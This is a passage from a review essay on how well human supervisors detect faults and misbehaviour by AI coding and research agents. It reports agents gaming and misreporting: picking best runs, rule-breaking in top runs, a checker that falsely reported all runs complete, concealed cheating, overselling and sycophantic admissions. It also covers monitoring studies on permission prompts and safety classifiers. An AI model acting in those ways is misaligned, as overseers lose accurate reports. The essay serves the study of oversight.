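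A supervisor who searches the files for such a number will find it and may feel reassured. An automatic search of this kind accepted at least 87% of the unsupported numbers. Asking which run produced the number is a much better test. But failing to find the source is weaker evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that looks for the right source, and most of the numbers it could not confirm turned out to be traceable.

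### Failed runs that go missing

Reporting only the best of many attempts can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the average, so a reader who sees only that run will think the new method is an improvement.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an earlier study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained without it.

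Luo and colleagues tested how two systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, score several candidate experiments and choose one to pursue or report. The choice should be based on training and validation results. The researchers took sets of five candidates and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 82% of trials before the change and 31.5% afterwards. It chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results in 0% of trials before the change and 49% afterwards. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less.

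Selecting the highest-scoring run can also favour rule-breaking. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeated the same task many times with several coding agents and found that a disproportionate share of the highest-scoring runs had broken the rules. Even the ordinary gains were partly specific to the data the agents had tuned on, and shrank by two thirds on data from a later year.

A run may be missing because the agent never started it, rather than because it failed and was discarded. In one of the traces from Lee and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a completion checker that used the script's list of runs, so the checker reported "41/41" and nothing missing, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on the same checker in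 later reviews.

Comparing the results with the original plan would have exposed the gap. A supervisor can do this by counting, without understanding the physics. Nobody expects a paper to include the crashes and short trial runs that agents produce while debugging. A count of all runs, with a reason for each exclusion, would distinguish these from failures that the agent should have reported.

### What the logs add to the paper

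Many of these cues can't be seen in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detects four kinds of flaw in research projects better when it also has the logs and code. For each kind, they assembled 200 cases, half of them flawed, and gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Hit rate, paper alone | False alarm rate, paper alone | Hit rate, with logs and code | False alarm rate, with logs and code |
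|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaking into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The remaining false alarms still matter when flaws are rarer than in the experiment. If one project in ten were flawed, only about 22% of the alarms would be real.

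The test also differed from normal supervision in ways that could have made it easier or harder. The researchers inserted some of the flaws by editing the code and logs, and these may be more obvious than natural flaws. The model was weaker than current ones. No human reviewers took part, and a physicist reading a paper in their own field might do better than chance without any logs.

Execution records can reveal faults even when the final number is right. In *ReproBridge* (2026), two people checked 818 attempts to reproduce published results, and two AI auditors then judged the same attempts from the records. Codex caught 79.5% of the invalid attempts and Claude caught 61.5%. More than 85% of the attempts each auditor flagged were invalid.

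Records are less useful for checking a report if they contain the same error. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a program that traces each number in a report back to its source. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their result files or logs, but none of the 25 whose records contained the same wrong result as the report. An AI model used as an auditor flagged 23 of those 25. But when it inspected scientific code, it flagged 36% of the correct programs over eight readings, even after Dong rewrote its instructions to reduce false alarms.

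### When the expert's answer is wrong

An answer that contradicts the supervisor's own may be correct. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics, most of which a leading specialist could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex with web access, got 49 of them right. The first marking had marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answer was correct in every such case.

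A supervisor who treated disagreement as proof of a mistake would have rejected those correct answers. But disagreement did point to real errors in weaker models. On one problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas that hold only in five dimensions, an error that an expert would probably have spotted.

What a disagreement indicates therefore depends on how often each side is wrong. If an agent made mistakes on 2% of problems and the experts on 10%, the experts' errors would cause most of the disagreements. The method that Chandra and colleagues describe could also miss mistakes that an expert and Astra both made. They went back to the solutions when an answer looked wrong, and matching answers would have given them no reason to do so.

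Astra's accuracy on these problems, each a well-defined calculation with a single answer, doesn't carry over to research in general. The open-ended projects of Lee and colleagues also require an agent to design the experiments and report them fairly. On those projects, the same model failed the integrity check on 4 of 15 papers and met the scientists' full requirements on none.

Errors in the reference answers also distort the evidence on how well cues work, because a correct alarm can be counted as a false one. When Dong read the auditor's alarms on supposedly clean results and datasets, some pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) likewise reports that expert regrading of leading physics benchmarks revealed broken evaluations.

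## When expert intuition can be trusted

Supervisors often act on a feeling before they can name the cue behind it. Psychologists have studied such judgements in firefighters, doctors, stockbrokers and other professionals, and have found both impressive skill and confident mistakes. Their work helps identify which of a supervisor's hunches about an agent are likely to be right.

### How fire commanders decide

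In one well-known case, a fire lieutenant led a hose crew into a house with a fire in the kitchen at the back. The crew sprayed water on the fire, but it kept flaring up again, and the lieutenant thought the water should have had more effect. He pulled the crew back to the living room, felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. As soon as they left, the floor where they had been standing collapsed into a fire in the basement, which he had had no reason to think existed. He attributed the decision to a sixth sense, which he believed every skilled commander had.

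The psychologist Gary Klein explained such decisions with the recognition-primed decision model, which he based on interviews with fire commanders about their hardest cases. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* reports that in over 80% of cases, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew the usual response to it. Klein and his colleagues had expected commanders to narrow their choice to two options and compare them, but they found evidence of this in less than 12% of cases.

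*Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) describes three levels of the model. At the simplest level, the commander matches the situation to a familiar type, and so knows what to expect, which cues matter and what to do. One firefighter took his hoses into a burning house because spraying from outside would have driven the fire deeper. He had considered the building's structure and its distance from neighbouring buildings, but insisted that he never made decisions.

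At the next level, events don't match the commander's expectations, and he has to look for another explanation. The lieutenant was at this level, because an ordinary kitchen fire should have weakened when sprayed with water. At the third level, the commander imagines carrying out a plan, changes it if he foresees a problem, and drops it if he can't find a fix. He takes the first workable plan rather than searching for the best one.

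In this model, a feeling that something is wrong can come from a failed prediction. Klein (2011) says in *Insight* that intuitions can feel like ESP but come from accumulated experience. A developer who asks for a one-line bug fix may feel uneasy when the agent opens its ninth file, because they expected it to need fewer. Someone who has never fixed such a bug doesn't know how many files to expect, so they have no reason to find the ninth unusual.

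Klein also looked at 25 poor decisions. Lack of experience was by far the most common cause, and lack of timely information was another. In some cases, the decision maker had all the information and explained each clue away. A supervisor could easily do the same with an agent that offers a plausible reason for every oddity.

These interviews show how commanders decide, but not how often they are right. People also retell the story of the lieutenant because the floor collapsed, and they would be less likely to retell a story about an unnecessary evacuation.

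### When simple formulas do better

Another group of psychologists compared expert judgements with actual outcomes, and the experts did much worse. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions made by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those from simple statistical formulas, for outcomes such as academic success or violence. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, yet were more accurate in almost every case. Robyn Dawes later showed that even formulas that give every factor the same weight can predict well.

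Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, cite a larger analysis of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas were more accurate than experts in 63 studies and less accurate in 8, with no difference in 65. So formulas did at least as well as experts in 94% of the studies.

One reason is that people are inconsistent. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test scores, then built a formula for each clinician that imitated their judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It weighted the scores roughly as the clinician did, but did so the same way every time. A supervisor's cues might likewise work better as a written checklist if the supervisor applies them unevenly from one session to the next.

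Daniel Kahneman, who later became known for his research on errors of judgement, interviewed candidates for officer training as a young man in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that these assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this unfounded confidence the illusion of validity.

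### The two conditions for skilled intuition

Klein had spent his career studying the successes of experts and Kahneman their failures, and they expected to disagree when they began working together. But they agreed on most points, including the conditions under which people develop skilled intuition.

Expert intuition can be trusted only if the environment contains stable relationships between cues and outcomes. There are probably early signs that a building is about to collapse, but probably no useful signs of where a share price will go next, because traders would already have acted on them. Outcomes can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good judgement improves a player's odds but doesn't guarantee a win.

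People also need enough practice to learn the cues, with fast, clear feedback. Someone who judges thousands of cases without learning the outcomes may become more confident but no more accurate.

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it depends largely on how well the available information fits together. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat each other can make a person very confident. An agent's plan, tests and final report may fit together because the same agent wrote them all. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who missed a hidden defect were highly confident in their solution.

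Kahneman and Klein's conditions fit an earlier review of professions, *Competence in experts*, in which Shanteau (1992) argues that competence depends on the task as well as the person.

| Experts' performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
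| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Most of the professions with poor results involve predicting what people will do, while those with good results more often involve judging things that stay the same, such as soil or grain. Supervising an agent involves both kinds of judgement, because the supervisor assesses the finished code and the behaviour of the agent that wrote it.

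Auditors are probably the closest match. They may be good at judging hard data, such as unpaid invoices, but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal and leads to overconfidence, because neither the experts nor the people around them can easily see where the skill ends. A developer who is excellent at finding bugs may therefore be much worse at recognising a false report and not realise it.

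It is also hard to tell who is an expert at supervising agents. Researchers often identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, but Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that an expert should be able to produce superior results repeatedly. Years of programming or hundreds of agent sessions don't show that a developer can do this.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

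Experience can also teach people the wrong lesson. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid and was always right. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself.

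Robin Hogarth called an environment like this "wicked", meaning that feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a "kind" environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and people can link it to the judgement they made.

Hogarth and colleagues look at whether the cases a person learns from match the cases they later judge. Their example is a manager who uses a test to choose job applicants. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, so part of the evidence is missing. The pool of applicants may change without the manager noticing, perhaps because the local university has lowered its admission standards. The people hired may also do well because they get excellent mentors, even if the test is useless.

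### How well agent supervision meets the conditions

Nobody seems to have tested these conditions on people who supervise agents, so the following comparison is an inference from the theory and from research on agents.

**Feedback is fast for some errors and absent for others.** A supervisor learns about a failing build within minutes. *Kind and Wicked* (2024), a programmer's blog post, calls computer science a kind environment because compilers flag errors immediately. That is true of errors a compiler can detect, but code that swallows an exception still compiles. Months later, that code may lose a customer's order without anyone connecting the loss to the session in which the agent wrote it. If nobody ever finds the flaw, the supervisor remembers the session as a success.

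The feedback supervisors get is also one-sided. If they investigate only suspicious runs, they find out about many of their false alarms but rarely about the problems they missed. They could catch only a small share of problems for years and still remember mostly the times they were right.

**Users get much more practice at spotting common problems than serious ones.** Regular users correct their agents constantly, so they have many chances to learn what a misread request looks like. But at Transluce's rate of 1.8%, even 750 sessions would contain only about 14 cases of severe overselling, and users would learn only from those they noticed. Hard-to-reverse damage was much rarer still in the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, and many users will never have seen a case before they need to recognise one.

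**Software is more stable than the models that write it.** A new test that passes on the old, broken code can't detect the bug, whichever model wrote the test. But habits can change with each new model, and companies release one every few months. A developer used to GPT-5.6 Sol might find Claude Opus 5 alarmingly slow, since it took nearly four times as many actions on the same tasks. The developer is like the manager whose pool of applicants has changed, and although the developer usually knows about the new model, the old hunch may feel just as convincing.

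**Supervisors' own actions can distort the evidence they learn from.** A developer who stops a run because it feels wrong never finds out whether it would have succeeded. Someone who gives up on using agents for database work after one bad result won't notice if later models do it well. Hogarth and colleagues call this the "hot stove" effect. Asking the agent can also mislead, because some agents agree with a user's false claims. A supervisor who accuses such an agent of a mistake may get an admission and count the hunch as correct, much as the physician counted his typhoid cases.

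**Training may remove cues without removing the problem.** A fire's warning signs aren't shaped by rewards, but an agent's can be. If training rewards working code more than honest reporting, as Tang and colleagues suspect, it may teach agents to leave out signs of trouble such as an admitted failure or a hesitant report. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to hide its cheating show that an agent can conceal misbehaviour, but they don't show how many of the usual cues training has weakened.

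Cues can also disappear without any deception. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an automatic controller in a factory may keep correcting for a growing fault, so the readings look normal until the fault is out of control. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, whereas code that replaces a missing exchange rate with 1.0 hides the failure.

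### Which hunches deserve more trust

If the theory carries over to agents, supervisors should trust a cue more when it depends on how software works and when they quickly find out whether they were right. The ratings below follow from that reasoning, and nobody has measured them.

| What the supervisor notices | Does the cue hold across models? | When does the supervisor find out if it was right? | Expected reliability |
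|---|---|---|---|
| The same command keeps failing in the same way | Mostly | Usually within minutes | High |
| The report contradicts something the supervisor can check | Yes | As soon as they check | High |
| An edit looks out of place in a familiar project | Yes, while the project stays similar | After reading the code | Fairly high |
| The run feels slow | No, it depends on the model and its settings | Often never, if they stop the run | Low |
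| The wording of the report seems evasive | Probably not | Only if they investigate | Low after a change of model |
| Nothing seems wrong | Unclear | Often never | Lowest |

Srinivasan and colleagues found that early counts of an agent's actions predicted success no better than chance, which fits the low rating for slow runs. However, a person who knows the project could predict success better.

The last row covers reassurance shortcuts. According to Kahneman and Klein, experts can be good at noticing that a situation breaks a familiar pattern, but people are bad at telling whether their own intuition is sound. A sense that something is odd at least points to something in the trace or the code, while a sense that all is well may only mean that the supervisor doesn't know what to look for.

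Whether to act on a hunch also depends on how much would be lost if it were wrong. A weak hunch can justify taking a minute to check one file, but not restarting and throwing away an hour of work that may be good.

Supervisors could also make their learning environment kinder. Hogarth and colleagues recommend this, and found that people judged probabilities quite accurately after experiencing many simulated outcomes. A supervisor could pick a few accepted runs at random each week, write down a guess about each, and check them thoroughly. This would provide some of the missing feedback on work that had seemed fine.

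### Why automation can wear away the skill it depends on

A supervisor's sense of what normal code looks like probably comes mostly from years of writing and debugging it. Agents now do much of that work, so supervisors may get less practice. Bainbridge described the same problem in factories and aircraft, where designers automated the tasks they could and left people to monitor the machine and take over when it failed.

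Skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has only watched the machine for years may have lost the skill to run it. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than normal work. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

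Operators also need to know what is happening at the moment. Those who ran a plant manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A developer who opens a trace after an agent has worked unsupervised for an hour lacks that feel, and has to reconstruct what the agent was doing before judging whether it made sense.

Even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms must do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Developers could approve a long series of permission prompts just as mechanically.

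*AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog series, applies her argument to people who monitor AI agents. The comparison is limited because a pilot can't stop an aircraft in the air to think, while a developer can usually pause an agent and spend an hour reading the code. Lack of time is therefore less of a problem for developers than loss of knowledge, since a pause helps only someone who can still understand the code.

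### A trial of AI help and coding skill

Bainbridge wrote about skills people already had. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help stops programmers from learning new ones. They did the work through an Anthropic fellowship programme.

The researchers recruited 52 people who had used Python for more than a year and wrote it at least weekly. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They randomly assigned 26 people to work with an AI assistant and 26 to work without one.

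After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio: writing a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and retrieving records while handling any that were missing. The assistant, a chat window running GPT-4o, could see the participant's code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

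Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the difference is fairly large (0.74 standard deviations), and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance. All 26 people with AI completed both tasks, while four of those without it ran out of time on the second.

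The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which matter most for catching an agent's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. They had not planned the breakdown by question type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. People without AI also scored higher at every level of coding experience, although the groups were small.

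Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The twelve who relied on it to write or debug their code averaged below 40%. Four of them kept asking it to find and fix problems, and that group was the slowest (31 minutes) and scored the lowest (24%). The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65% and took 22 minutes. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%.

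These patterns don't prove that asking better questions improves learning, because participants chose how to use the assistant. People who cared more about understanding the library may have asked more about it and also studied the code more closely.

The trial also measured knowledge a few minutes after a short task, so it can't show whether the gap lasts, and it didn't test whether participants could supervise an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because users spend less time working out what to ask. That is plausible, but a developer who reviews agents' work all day may also learn things the quiz didn't cover.

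### Evidence from puzzles and programming contests

Two other studies with weaker designs point in a similar direction. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, versus 3.86 for those who hadn't. People who struggled may have been more likely to ask, so the raw gap doesn't show that AI help made them worse. But judging participants by their speed with AI would have overestimated how well they did alone, and managers who judge a developer's skill by output produced with an agent may also overestimate it.

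*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It examined their practice records for signs that AI was replacing their own effort. Stronger signs were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. Among newer users who reached one major contest, a larger shift towards this style of practice was associated with better results without AI. The study suggests that the contests select people who use AI to supplement their practice. If so, two developers could produce equally good work with an agent but differ greatly in how well they could check it.

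### Keeping the skill

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't feasible. She also noted that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get little practice with failures. Developers might similarly write and debug some code without an agent, and practise on recorded sessions with known faults.

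The practice faults should probably not be used in live work. Bainbridge considered raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the machine. Recorded sessions avoid that problem and can include failures that are too rare or too damaging to learn from on the job. But no simulator can include faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge advised that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

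## How often people catch bad agent actions

Researchers can measure how often people catch an agent's mistakes by planting some and counting how many are found. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants found 39% of the defects planted in finished code. In a much larger Anthropic experiment on agents' requests for permission to run commands, people caught a far smaller share.

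### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

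The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also tested the classifier behind auto mode on the same commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had rejected. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
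| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through.

People also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like habit or fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If its position depended on how the session went, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start.

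Anthropic reports no false alarm rate from the experiment for either the testers or the classifier. That rate matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught every dangerous one. In everyday use, people reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at the same rate, they were about 4.5 times as likely to reject a dangerous command as a harmless one, so at least some of them were reading the prompts. The payroll company Gusto reported that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but not how many of those blocks were justified.

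It is also unclear how far the result applies to experienced supervisors. Anthropic didn't select the testers for their experience with agents, and none worked on their own code. A developer who knows a project is more likely to notice that a command deletes the wrong folder, and has more to lose if it runs. The testers may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The experiment covered only clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often people notice a weakened test or a false report.

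Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment. Still, a gap this large is unlikely to come from small flaws in the design. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Someone checking one risky change may well be more alert than someone answering a fiftieth prompt, but the experiment didn't test this.

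### Prompts and plans in everyday use

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The rate alone doesn't show this, because careful users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all of them were harmless.

The 39% also doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch, since a user can reject a sound plan because they want something else. But it does show that people will object when the agent gives them a short document about what it will build. They see far more permission prompts than plans, dozens or hundreds a day by Anthropic's estimate, often while they are busy with something else.

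Many commands run without a person reviewing them first. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any Python command, and a Python script can do almost anything, including delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. A supervisor who sees half of the dangerous commands and catches 14% of those would stop only 7% of all dangerous commands.

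Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The share among flagged sessions in auto mode was 2.4%.

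These sessions suggest that manual approval lets serious harm through on real projects as well. They are weaker evidence that auto mode is safer, because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

### Complacency when a system usually works

Psychologists studied this kind of failure long before coding agents existed. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than one should because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it makes people miss failures. Participants in a simplified flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. The system sometimes missed an engine fault, which the participants then had to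 catch.

Participants whose system had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

Developers who answer permission prompts are usually in the situation that produced complacency, because the agent's commands are nearly always fine and the developers have other work to do. If the finding also applies to them, they should catch more bad actions by spending ten minutes only on reviewing a session than by spreading that time over a hundred interruptions.

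Experience may not help people much in catching bad agent actions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, in which people follow bad advice from a decision aid or overlook a problem because the aid didn't mention it. An agent's final report can have the same effect on a reviewer who reads it before the diff.

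### Missing what is rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if searching is their only task. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in their study missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

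*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether the effect holds for experts doing their real job, in this case breast cancer screening at a large hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal work of 14 radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which was still low enough to feel like ordinary work.

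Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing that it was a study.

| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Study session, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists could see the cancers they had missed. Of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, all six radiologists found the same seven in the study session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but one might expect radiologists to take more care in normal work, when they believe the patients are real.

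Evans and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, people become less willing to call an unclear case a target and stop searching sooner. Their figures fit this account. During normal work, the radiologists were 3.5 times as likely to flag a case with cancer as one without, compared with 3.3 times in the study session. They could tell the two apart about equally well in both settings, but they raised fewer alarms when cancer was rare. However, the drop in false alarms was small enough to be due to chance.

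Wandering attention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. A supervisor who has become too reluctant to object could question more borderline cases and accept the extra false alarms, but this wouldn't help someone who has stopped paying attention. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that airport screeners also tend to miss rare targets, and that researchers have found the effect hard to reduce.

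Serious misbehaviour by agents is probably rare enough for the effect to matter, but reading a command differs from searching an image. Rarity also can't fully explain Anthropic's result, because its testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands while the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. The radiologists' whole task was to find cancer, while the testers thought they were there to code.

### What expertise improves

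The largest study of expertise in agent use, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user more often corrected the agent or was corrected by it.

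The ratings measure a person's expertise in the task at hand, not across their career. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by telling the agent exactly which rules a script must enforce and noticing the case the script gets wrong.

The strictest outcome measure was verified success. It required a model to judge that the user had achieved their goal, and the transcript to contain at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation.

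| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after the session hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written after the session hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to help much more than going on to master it. In sessions that ran into errors, failed tests or an unhappy user, verified success also rose with expertise, from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation, which makes it less likely that experts did better because they chose easier tasks.

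The study is good evidence that people who understand a task steer agents better. We can learn little from it about whether they catch misbehaviour, because it had no independent record of what the agent did wrong. If an agent weakens a test, reports that everything passes and gets a "thanks, looks good" from the user, the session can count as a verified success because the user was fooled.

Noticing a problem can also lower a session's success score, because pushback counts as evidence of trouble. Suppose two developers get the same faulty code. One accepts it, while the other notices the fault and objects but runs out of time before the agent fixes it. The session of the developer who accepted the code would score higher.

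The expertise rating is also partly circular, because correcting the agent raises a user's rating. Expertise would therefore correlate with corrections even if years of experience made no difference. Users with more expertise also let the agent do more per prompt, about 12 actions in expert sessions and 5 in novice ones. They may be better at recognising bad actions but still miss more of them because they have more to check.

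### How well developers judge AI's effect on their work

Asking supervisors how much they catch may be less reliable than planting faults, though it would take much less work. Developers can badly misjudge how AI affects their work, even on something as easy to measure as time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

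Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, based on the hours the developers themselves had recorded for each task.

The slowdown finding is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with newer tools. For ten developers from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For 47 new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

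METR considers these estimates too low, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Other developers worked on something else while the agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) still concludes that recent models probably do speed developers up, and that this kind of trial no longer measures the gain reliably.

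The newest study, METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot didn't measure how either model compares with working without AI.

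Developers now report even larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, while median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

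Much of the reported speed-up may be real, since the tools have improved so much. But the only study METR knows of that compared perceived and measured gains for the same people on the same measure is its own trial with 16 developers, which is a small basis for conclusions about developers in general. Judging how many faults one notices is also different from judging time saved, and probably harder, because developers get so little feedback on the faults they miss. Developers' own estimates of how many faults they catch therefore deserve little weight until somebody checks them against known faults.

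### The missing study

No published study seems to have measured how often experienced supervisors catch known faults while an agent works on the supervisors' own projects. Existing studies each have part of the design needed to measure this.

| Study | Experienced people | Their own work | Known faults |
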